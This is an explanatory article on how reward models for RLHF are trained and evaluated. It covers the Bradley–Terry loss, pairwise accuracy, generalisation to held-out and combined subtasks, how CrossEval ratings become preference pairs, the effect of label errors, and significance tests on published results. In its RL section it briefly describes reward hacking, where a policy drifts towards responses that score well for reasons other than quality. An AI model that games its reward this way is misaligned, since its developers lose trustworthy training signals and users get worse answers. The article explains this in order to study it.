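# How well reward models generalise across capability subtasks and combined skills

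## What a reward model learns and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on recorded preferences, usually a person's choice between two responses, so that its scores agree with those preferences. They then use the scores in place of human judgement to select among responses or to train the language model further. Training with these scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

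No collection of preferences covers every task. A developer may train a reward model on preference pairs about everyday questions and school mathematics, then apply it to computer code, or to a request that needs both code and a web search. The model generalises if its scores still track quality on these new tasks. Most published results on this are accuracy figures, which are easy to misread without some idea of how the training works.

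### Why developers train on preferences

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. Almost anyone can compare two answers for tact or level of detail, even though nobody can write a formula for tact or for the right amount of detail. The standard recipe has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Second, they collect preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Third, they have the language model answer a large set of prompts and adjust it towards the responses that the reward model scores highly.

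Some tasks need no learned scorer, because a program can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys these rule-based rewards alongside learned ones. Rule-based rewards only work for tasks with checkable answers, and much of what people ask of a language model has no such answer.

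A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, includes a prompt that lists the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen response says the triangle is acute and scalene. A rejected response calls it obtuse, after claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. The label can come from a human annotator, another language model or an answer key. For instance, *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made mathematics pairs by sampling several solutions to a problem and pairing those that reached the right answer with those that did not.

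A preference pair records which response was chosen but not why. If the chosen responses in a training set are both more correct and longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can fit the labels by tracking either property, and the labels alone don't show which one it learned.

### From pairs to scores

The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small change at the end. The prompt and one response go in together, the network computes an internal vector at the last token, and a linear layer turns that vector into a single number, $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$:

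$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of the pairwise logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the human choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. With a gap of 3 in the correct direction, the loss falls to about 0.05. The loss is also steeper for the reversed pair, with a slope of 0.69 compared with 0.05 for the pair with a gap of 3, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly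 have the most influence on training.

The gap between two responses' scores also reflects how much annotators disagree. If they split 69 to 31 on a pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8 and rises if the scores move further apart. A reward model trained this way estimates how often people would choose one response over the other, which matches correctness only as far as the labels do.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to both changes neither the probability nor the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4. The loss therefore does not require a score of 1.2 to mean the same thing on different prompts.

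### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N sampling, the language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the response with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

The policy's parameters do not change. N is often small. Yu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both drew 16 responses per prompt when they tested reward models this way.

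Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy $\pi$ answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

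The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy can move towards responses that score well for reasons other than their quality, which is called reward hacking.

Reward model errors do more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N samples from a fixed policy, so a scoring error matters only when it affects a sampled response. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the scores, so an error that raises the score of an odd style of answer will make that style more common.

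### Pairwise accuracy and what it leaves out

The standard test uses preference pairs that the reward model has not trained on. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the RewardBench test set, score the chosen and the rejected response separately and count a win when the chosen one scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins over $n$ pairs:

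$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]$$

Guessing which of two responses is preferred gives an accuracy of 50%, but the highest achievable accuracy depends on the test set. Lambert and colleagues put it at about 60 to 70% for older test sets made of annotators' preferences, because the annotators disagreed among themselves. For RewardBench, they therefore looked for pairs with a verifiable reason for the label, such as a bug in the rejected code. An accuracy of 70% could be close to the maximum on one test set and mediocre on another.

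Accuracy also depends on how many responses the reward model has to compare. Malik and colleagues set one correct response against three incorrect ones in most of RewardBench 2, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% for a pair to 25%. A reward model that won each pairwise comparison 80% of the time would, if the comparisons were independent, beat all three incorrect responses only about 51% of the time. Accuracies from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable.

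A reward model's average accuracy can also differ widely from its accuracy on a particular capability. The top reward model in the results of Malik and colleagues averaged 84.1% over six domains, but scored 98.4% on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones and 66.3% on following precise instructions. Accuracy should be reported by subtask (a part of a benchmark that tests one capability or one combination of capabilities) because anyone planning to use the model for precise instruction following would want that separate figure.

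Even when accuracy is measured on a single subtask, it ignores the size of the score gap. Scores of 1.2 against 0.4 count as one win, and so do 0.401 against 0.400. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it can matter for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold, other things equal.

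Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how well a reward model compares responses to different prompts. Suppose prompt A has responses scored 2.0 and 1.0, and prompt B has responses scored 0.5 and −0.5. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses overall keeps both of A's. If 2 is added to each of B's scores, the developer keeps one response from each prompt instead, but pairwise accuracy and every best-of-N choice stay the same because the order within each prompt hasn't changed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, showed that this matters when developers use scores to filter training data. They trained matched reward models on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, with and without a loss term that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the version without the term had the higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%.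 But when each version kept its top-scoring 30% of responses, those kept by the version without the term had a mean rating 0.118 points lower. Both differences are small, but the result held for every random seed and at both sizes.

### Scalar models, generative models and LLM judges

The reward model described so far outputs only a number and is usually called a scalar reward model. Two other kinds of scorer appear in the same rankings.

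| Scorer | Input | Output | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and one response | A number | Yes |
| Generative reward model | Prompt and one or more responses | A written analysis with a score or a verdict | Yes |
| LLM judge | Instructions, prompt and usually two responses | An explanation and a choice or grade | None |

Papers differ on whether LLM judges count as generative reward models. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classes them as such, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the two as separate. The distinction is useful for studying generalisation because a scalar or generative reward model has a set of training pairs, and one can check whether it includes a given kind of task. An LLM judge is a general language model that follows instructions in its prompt. It has no such set, so no task is held out for it in the same sense,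 though its earlier training may have covered the task heavily or hardly at all.

Some designs mix the types. Critic-RM, by Yu and colleagues, writes a critique of a single response and then computes a continuous score from the response and the critique. Another kind, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

Comparing the accuracy of scalar and generative reward models takes some care. A scalar model almost never produces an exact tie, whereas a judge that grades from 1 to 10 often does, and a judge that sees two responses side by side may favour the first. Malik and colleagues tested their generative scorers in two ways, picking the best of four responses and rating each response alone, and reported whichever worked better for each model. This is a sensible way to find out what a judge can do, but it gives the judge a second try that scalar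 models do not get.

### Three meanings of generalisation

Every reward model has to generalise to some degree, because its training set can include only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible responses of just ten tokens. Pan and colleagues add that the problem gets harder during reinforcement learning, because the changing policy produces responses increasingly far from the training data and the reward model must extrapolate. But "generalises well" can refer to different tests. A reward model might, for example, be trained on pairs that cover school mathematics and coding separately, with no pairs that involve outside tools.

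One test uses new prompts of a familiar kind, such as "A train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The reward model was trained on many comparisons between answers to similar problems, so only the numbers are new when it has to prefer 15:45 to 15:35. Accuracy on pairs set aside at random from the training collection measures little more than how well the model judges answers to new prompts of familiar kinds.

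A held-out subtask is a kind of task absent from the training pairs. If those pairs include no tool use, for example, a held-out prompt might be "Check the forecast for Oslo and book the tennis court on the driest day this week." The responses contain calls to a weather service and a booking system. A good response reads the forecast before booking, while a bad one might book based on a made-up forecast. No training pair required the reward model to judge whether a claim matches a tool's output. If it still ranks the two responses correctly, the ability must come from the language model it was built on or from something more general in the training pairs.

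The remaining test combines familiar capabilities in a new way, as in the prompt "Write a function that counts the ways to climb n stairs in steps of one or two, and prove that it is correct." Code and mathematical reasoning both appear in training, but never in the same response. One answer might have a correct function but a circular proof, while another has a sound proof but a function that fails when n is 1. The reward model has to detect both flaws, check that each proof concerns the function given with it, and weigh the flaws against each other. CrossEval, a benchmark of human-rated responses, includes such combinations.

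Research on policies gives some reason to expect different results from these tests. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained language models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models could solve problems with arithmetic structures absent from training, though performance on some structures remained fragile. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks remained effective when the structure of the problems changed but brought only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills. These findings are only suggestive for reward models, which score answers rather than produce them.

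In practice the tests can overlap. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025), a study of reward models for robots, kept the tasks of opening a drawer and opening a door out of training. Each is a new task that also combines moving to an object with manipulating it. The same can happen with text. If a reward model without tool use in its training pairs scores badly on prompts that need both tool use and coding, the cause may be the combination or the tool use alone.

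## How human ratings become preference pairs

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CrossEval to test language models rather than reward models. Its annotators rated responses one at a time, so the benchmark has no preference pairs. Yu and colleagues later built pairs from the ratings. A reward model's accuracy on CrossEval therefore depends partly on how the annotators rated responses and on which pairs Yu and colleagues kept.

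### How CrossEval collected its ratings

CrossEval has 100 prompts for each of 14 capabilities. Seven are single capabilities (English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long context and Spanish), and seven combine two of these, such as tool use and coding. Zhong and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of tasks for each capability. Annotators generally picked a task at random from the taxonomy and wrote a prompt for it, so the prompts cover unusual tasks as well as popular ones. Reviewers then selected the final 100 for each capability, of which 10% are easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. In English, an easy prompt contains a single request, while a hard one contains at least five or requires expert knowledge.

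The prompts have no reference answers because open-ended questions often have no single correct answer, some prompts were too hard even for college-level experts, and some answers, such as today's temperature, change daily. The team instead collected three responses to each prompt, aiming for one of low, one of medium and one of high quality. They sampled these at random from Llama and GPT models of different strengths, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 405B and several versions of GPT-4. If a prompt involved reasoning, image recognition or tool use and all three responses had noticeable errors, the team supplied one response by hand.

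Two experts then independently rated each response from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining each rating. A 1 means a terrible response, a 3 a middling one, and a 5 a nearly perfect one. The benchmark has 4,200 responses and 8,400 ratings.

In one of the reasoning prompts, Jane wins the lottery and spends $1.50 on the first day, $3 on the second, $4.50 on the third, and so on until she spends her last $300. The question is how much she won. One response had the answer $309 and got ratings of 1 and 2. Another had $876 and got 2 and 1. The third had the correct answer, $30,150, and got 3 and 5. The expert who gave it a 3 accepted the answer but found the explanation confusing.

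### How far the raters agreed

Zhong and colleagues began with a pilot on 30% of the prompts, where the two raters often disagreed. They ran two more rounds, revising the guidelines after each one, and then had the trained annotators rate the full set.

| Stage | Same rating from both raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 33.65% | 0.48 |
| Second round | 45.79% | 0.66 |
| Third round | 47.38% | 0.73 |
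| Full set | 54.93% | 0.76 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same response. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from across all responses. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when two ratings of the same response differ, on average, as much as two random ratings. For ratings on a scale, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference, so ratings of 2 and 3 have a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16.

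The lottery ratings were (1,2), (2,1) and (3,5). For another CrossEval prompt, a request for 1970s horror films set in the woods or at a summer camp, the ratings were (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). Across these six responses, the squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 0, 0 and 0, so their average, $D_o$, is 1. The average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the twelve is 3.03. Alpha is therefore $1 - 1/3.03 \approx 0.67$, even though the two ratings matched for only three of the six responses.

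The full set also combines a fairly high alpha (0.76) with many mismatches (54.93% exact agreement). If alpha counted every mismatch equally, it could reach only about $1 - 0.4507/0.80 \approx 0.44$, because random pairs mismatch at most about 80% of the time with five possible ratings. The reported alpha must therefore count small mismatches less than large ones, and its high value indicates that most of the disagreements were small.

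The rise in alpha from 0.48 to 0.76 may overstate how much the ratings improved, for two reasons. In the second and third rounds, new raters read the earlier annotations before giving their own ratings. This may have taught them the criteria, but it may also have pulled their ratings towards the ones they had just read. Alpha also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If $D_o$ stays at 1 but the responses are more alike, so that $D_e$ falls from 3 to 2, alpha drops from 0.67 to 0.50. Collecting responses of low, medium and high quality therefore raises alpha without making the raters any better at telling two similar responses apart.

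### From ratings to pairs

Yu and colleagues average the two ratings of each response and compare the averages of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, they label the response with the higher average "chosen" and the other "rejected". They leave out pairs with equal averages.

Suppose responses A, B and C have ratings of (2,3), (4,4) and (4,4). Their averages are 2.5, 4 and 4. B and C each beat A, which makes two preference pairs, but they tie with each other, so that comparison is dropped. The lottery prompt also gives two pairs, because its averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 4. Averaging hides a disagreement about its two wrong answers, since one set of ratings favours $876 and the other favours $309. The film prompt, with averages of 2, 3 and 4, gives three pairs.

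Each response has two whole-number ratings, so the smallest difference in average rating that can make a pair is half a point. Ratings of (3,4) and (3,3) make a pair only because one rater gave the first response a 4 instead of a 3. That pair counts as much in pairwise accuracy as one with ratings of (5,5) and (1,1).

Yu and colleagues applied the rule to four single skills (English, reasoning, coding, and tool use) and three combinations (coding and reasoning, tool use and reasoning, and tool use and coding). They kept 1,181 pairs. Each of the seven subtasks has 100 prompts with three possible pairs per prompt, so they kept 56% of 2,100 possible pairs if they used every prompt. That averages about 169 pairs per subtask, but they report only the total, and the number could vary a lot between subtasks.

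The total of 1,181 pairs also casts some doubt on the assumption behind the 56%. A prompt with three responses can give three pairs, two pairs or none, but not one, because if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. If all 700 prompts had given at least two pairs, there would be at least 1,400, so at least 110 prompts must have given none. Either the raters gave all three responses the same average on those prompts, which would be surprising given the plan to collect responses of different quality, or Yu and colleagues left some prompts out. If they left some out, more than 56% of the pairs from the prompts they used had different averages.

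### Other ways to make pairs

Requiring a minimum gap between scores removes the pairs whose labels depend on the smallest differences. For some of their training data, drawn from the HelpSteer2 dataset, Yu and colleagues combined each response's scores on several attributes and kept a pair only if the combined scores differed by more than 0.1. The same threshold would have no effect on CrossEval, where unequal averages always differ by at least 0.5.

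The ratings in *HelpSteer2* went through much more filtering than CrossEval's. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added two more annotators when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2, and kept only the three ratings that agreed most. They also removed about 10% of the samples because the annotators still disagreed too much. In all, they and their vendor excluded about half of the annotations. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. It has little code, because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it and Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages.

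Annotators can also compare the two responses directly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated both responses from HelpSteer2 and then chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators had to prefer one response unless they considered both invalid. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, there was still a consistent preference for one response. Deriving pairs from ratings and dropping the ties can therefore discard real preferences. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that pairs derived from ratings worked relatively poorly for training Bradley–Terry reward models.

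Direct comparison still produces ties. Wang and colleagues first removed the 10% of samples in which even the three closest votes were more than 2 points apart. For the rest, they averaged the three closest votes and rounded to the nearest whole number, so votes of −1, −1 and 1 became 0. They also dropped the 22% of samples that came out at 0, which left 7,118 pairs.

The HelpSteer papers measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more. For the direct comparisons, kappa rose from 0.489 in the raw votes to 0.843 after outlying votes and high-disagreement samples were removed, and to 0.878 without the zeros. Much of that rise occurs because the procedure removes disagreement. If five annotators vote −1, −1, −1, 2 and 3, only the three −1 votes are kept, and the pair enters the dataset with no record of the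 two people who preferred the other response. The kappa of 0.878 measures agreement only among the votes that were kept, so it is weak evidence about how often a new annotator would agree with the label.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale and similar filtering on 40,476 comparisons, but with specialists for some subjects. Code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and science and mathematics annotators needed a relevant degree. The instructions also varied by subject. Code annotators considered whether a response had enough comments and followed established coding styles, so the chosen response might be more readable rather than more correct. A reward model that prefers working but uncommented code could lose accuracy on such pairs even if it correctly judges whether the code runs.

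Votes on a website are another source of labels. Yu and colleagues tested their reward models on 3,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a set of Reddit responses. In each pair, the response with the higher average score or vote count became the chosen one. Votes are easy to collect and come from many people. But a vote count can also depend on how many people saw a response and how early it appeared, so a small difference in votes is weak evidence that one response is better.

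Omni-RewardBench, by contrast, includes ties. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Reward*, had three annotators judge each pair against a written criterion and label it as a win for either response or as a tie. The tasks involve text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. For a prompt about what superposition means in quantum physics, a response about wave functions wins if the criterion is research-level precision, while one about a spinning coin wins if the criterion is that a lay reader can picture the idea. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their samples for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences, leaving 3,725. CrossEval's raters had no written criterion for each prompt, so two experts with different readers in mind could rate the same response differently.

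Yu and colleagues built their mathematics training pairs from problems in the GSM8K and MATH datasets. The pairs needed no ratings because each contained one correct and one incorrect answer. On the lottery prompt, this rule would give the same two pairs as the averaged ratings. The labels are reliable for the final answer, but they don't account for the explanation that one CrossEval rater found confusing, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as chosen.

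### What label errors do to measured accuracy

Each of these rules will sometimes label the worse response as chosen. Suppose a reward model picks the better response with probability $a$, and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong. The reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its mistakes are independent of the label errors, the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

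With $a = 0.90$ and $e = 0.15$, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores $0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$, or 78%. A perfect reward model would score only 85%.

| True accuracy | 5% label errors | 15% label errors | 25% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| 100% | 95% | 85% | 75% |

Label errors also shrink the measured differences between reward models. The formula simplifies to $e + a(1-2e)$, so with 15% label errors, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7 on average. The expected order of the two reward models stays the same, but the smaller gap makes them more likely to be ranked in the wrong order on a small test set.

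Comparisons between subtasks are less reliable. A reward model with a true accuracy of 90% on every subtask would score 86% on a subtask with 5% label errors and 70% on one with 25%. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the model generalises badly to the second subtask, when the gap comes from the label errors.

If the annotators' and the reward model's mistakes are not independent, measured accuracy can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. It will be higher if both overrate confident but wrong answers, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. With $a = 0.90$ and $e = 0.15$, measured accuracy could range from 75%, if none of the reward model's mistakes fell on mislabelled pairs, to 95%, if all of them did.

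The raters' agreement gives a rough estimate of $e$ for CrossEval. Suppose an alpha of 0.76 means that 76% of the variation in single ratings reflects real differences in quality. Averaging two ratings raises that share to $2 \times 0.76/(1 + 0.76) \approx 0.86$. If quality and rating errors both follow bell curves, the worse of two responses would have the higher average about 12% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because Yu and colleagues dropped the ties, or higher, because responses to the same prompt may differ less than responses from across the whole benchmark. The estimate suggests that the 15% in the example is realistic.

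Errors in CrossEval's labels can also cluster. Each response belongs to two possible pairs, so if the raters overrate one response, the labels for both pairs may be wrong. The 1,181 pairs therefore provide less independent information than 1,181 pairs from separate prompts would.

Wrong labels in the training pairs can also make the reward model itself worse. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B model on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets. On RewardBench, the HelpSteer2 version averaged 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for the best of the others, even though HelpSteer2 has only about ten thousand response pairs. The researchers credit both the quality of the annotations and the use of detailed ratings in training. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label errors.

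### Why some pairs are easier than others

Even with perfect labels, a reward model's accuracy depends on how much the two responses in each pair differ in quality. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of pairs with a clear difference and 60% of close pairs. It would score 88% on a subtask where 20% of the pairs are close, and 74% on one where 60% are close. Removing the close pairs would raise both scores to 95% without any change to the reward model.

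Dropping ties removes many of these close pairs. On Omni-RewardBench, the accuracy of the reward model that Jin and colleagues trained fell from 73.68% when the test left out ties to 65.36% when it included them. Zhong and colleagues cite a drop in human agreement on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, from 81% when judges only pick a winner to 63% when they can also call a tie. Both drops are partly due to having three options instead of two, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Still, a reward model used in best-of-N sampling must rank both near-equal and clearly different responses, and a test without ties gives little evidence of how it handles the near-equal ones.

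Pairing responses of different quality also makes them easier to rank. A small model's answer may contain an obvious mistake that a large model avoids, so a reward model can rank the two without detecting subtle differences. In best-of-N sampling, all the responses come from one policy and may be much more alike.

Both effects probably vary across subtasks. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o grade new responses from several Llama models to the CrossEval prompts. After the grades were converted back to the 1–5 scale, Llama 3.1 405B outscored Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 0.62 points in reasoning, 0.57 in coding, 0.38 in English, 0.23 in tool use and 0.21 in the combined skill of tool use and coding. If the benchmark's low- and high-quality responses came from these two models, the typical gap between them would be about three times as large in reasoning as in tool use and coding.

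The team wrote some responses by hand, but only for prompts involving reasoning, image recognition or tool use, so no pair in the English and coding subtasks includes one. In tool use, a prompt might have two poor responses from models and one good response from a person. That would give two easy pairs and a third that is close or tied. The narrow gap between the models would make tool use look hard, while the handwritten responses would make some of its pairs easy. The published totals don't show which effect is larger.

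English may have the opposite problem, with fewer outright failures and more differences of taste. Zhong and colleagues compared four LLM judges with the human ratings, and every judge's correlation with them was lowest in English. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50 in English and 0.73 in reasoning. This could mean that the English ratings are noisier, that the English responses are closer in quality, or that LLM judges are worse at grading English. Either of the first two would also lower a reward model's accuracy on English pairs, however good the model is.

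The share of near-ties can vary greatly within one dataset. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found that preferences on general, science and code prompts clustered around −2 and 2, meaning that one response was clearly better, while preferences on multilingual prompts clustered around 0. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, so most models answered them about equally well. But a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and it may have trained them to judge more cautiously. Either way, leaving out the zeros removes a larger share of the multilingual pairs than of the code pairs, and many of the remaining multilingual labels reflect only a slight preference.

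## Accuracy on single and combined capabilities in CrossEval

Yu and colleagues tested six scorers on their 1,181 CrossEval pairs. Four are reward models that they trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same preference pairs. One of these is a standard scalar reward model. The other three write a critique of a response before scoring it. They are CLoud, which Yu and colleagues reimplemented from another group's design, and their own Critic-RM-Summ and Critic-RM-Rank, which differ in how they refine the critiques used for training. The last two scorers are Llama 3.1 70B Instruct itself, without the reward training, and the larger 405B version, both used as LLM judges.

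The training pairs came from datasets of general chat (ChatArena and AlpacaFarm), helpfulness (HelpSteer2), complex instructions and coding (Evol-Instruct) and safety (PKU-SafeRLHF), plus synthetic pairs for mathematics and safety. Yu and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the test sets. None of the sources is a tool-use dataset, so tool use and its two combinations are nominally held-out subtasks. Coding and reasoning is closer to a new combination of skills that the training data covers.

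The table gives each scorer's pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Subtask | Standard | CLoud | Critic-RM-Summ | Critic-RM-Rank | 70B judge | 405B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.3 | 60.3 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 64.4 |
| Reasoning | 72.7 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| Coding | 70.8 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Tool use | 75.2 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 77.4 | 80.2 |
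| Coding + reasoning | 68.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Tool use + reasoning | 72.0 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 69.5 | 75.6 |
| Tool use + coding | 72.4 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

The paper gives Critic-RM-Summ's average as 73.0, but the model's seven accuracies average 73.2. The appendix lists the combination of coding and reasoning twice and omits that of tool use and reasoning, though the results table names all three combinations.

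On CrossEval, Critic-RM-Rank has the highest average of the four reward models, 4.6 points above the standard one. In the abstract of their November 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM improves on standard reward models and LLM judges by 3.7% to 7.3% on benchmarks including RewardBench and CrossEval. The 7.3% figure is the gain over the 405B judge on RewardBench. On CrossEval, that judge's average is higher than that of either Critic-RM variant, though only slightly higher than Critic-RM-Rank's.

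### How much could be chance

Yu and colleagues give no error bars, but it's possible to estimate them. If a subtask has $n$ independent pairs and the reward model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The seven subtasks average 169 pairs each. With that many pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 63% to 77%. A subtask with only 100 pairs would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

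The formula is too optimistic for CrossEval, where pairs from one prompt share responses. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on two pairs from the same prompt. For CrossEval, $m$ averages between 2 and 3. Nobody has published $\rho$, but it is unlikely to be zero. Even a scalar model that scored three responses at random would have an average $\rho$ of 1/9, because its scores have to be consistent: if it puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. With $m = 2.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the correction is about 1.2, which raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 4.2.

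The standard model's accuracies on English and tool use differ by 15.9 points, which is enough to tell them apart given a standard error of about 6 points after the correction. Its other six accuracies are much harder to tell apart. They range from 68.3% to 75.2%, and their standard deviation of 2.3 points is less than the 3.5 points that sampling alone would typically produce if the true accuracies were identical. The results therefore give no reason to think that the standard model judges tool use better than coding, or coding better than coding and reasoning together.

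Comparing two reward models on the same subtask calls for a different calculation. Both models face the same pairs, and both will tend to fail on the ones with misleading labels or nearly equal responses. Those shared failures say nothing about which model is better. A paired test such as McNemar's ignores them and counts only the pairs on which exactly one of the models is right. If the first model alone is right on $b$ pairs and the second alone on $c$ pairs, then

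$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a $z$ above 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time if the models were equally accurate.

On coding and reasoning, Critic-RM-Rank leads the standard model by 11.0 points, or about 19 of 169 pairs. The $z$ for this lead depends on how often the two models disagree, which Yu and colleagues don't report and which can't be worked out from the accuracies they give. If the models disagree on 35 pairs, with Critic-RM-Rank right on 27 and the standard model on 8, then $z = 19/\sqrt{35} \approx 3.2$. If they disagree on 67 pairs, split 43 to 24, $z$ falls to 2.3. The next table therefore gives $z$ under two assumptions. The first is that the two scorers disagree on 20% of pairs, which is plausible for models with the same base and training data. The second is that their errors are unrelated, which gives the same answer as an ordinary unpaired comparison.

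| Comparison | Gap in points | $z$ with 20% disagreement | $z$ with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-RM-Rank over standard, coding + reasoning | 11.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Critic-RM-Rank over standard, tool use + coding | 6.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Critic-RM-Rank over standard, tool use | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Critic-RM-Rank over standard, average | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Critic-RM-Summ over standard, average | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
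| CLoud over standard, average | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 405B judge over Critic-RM-Rank, average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

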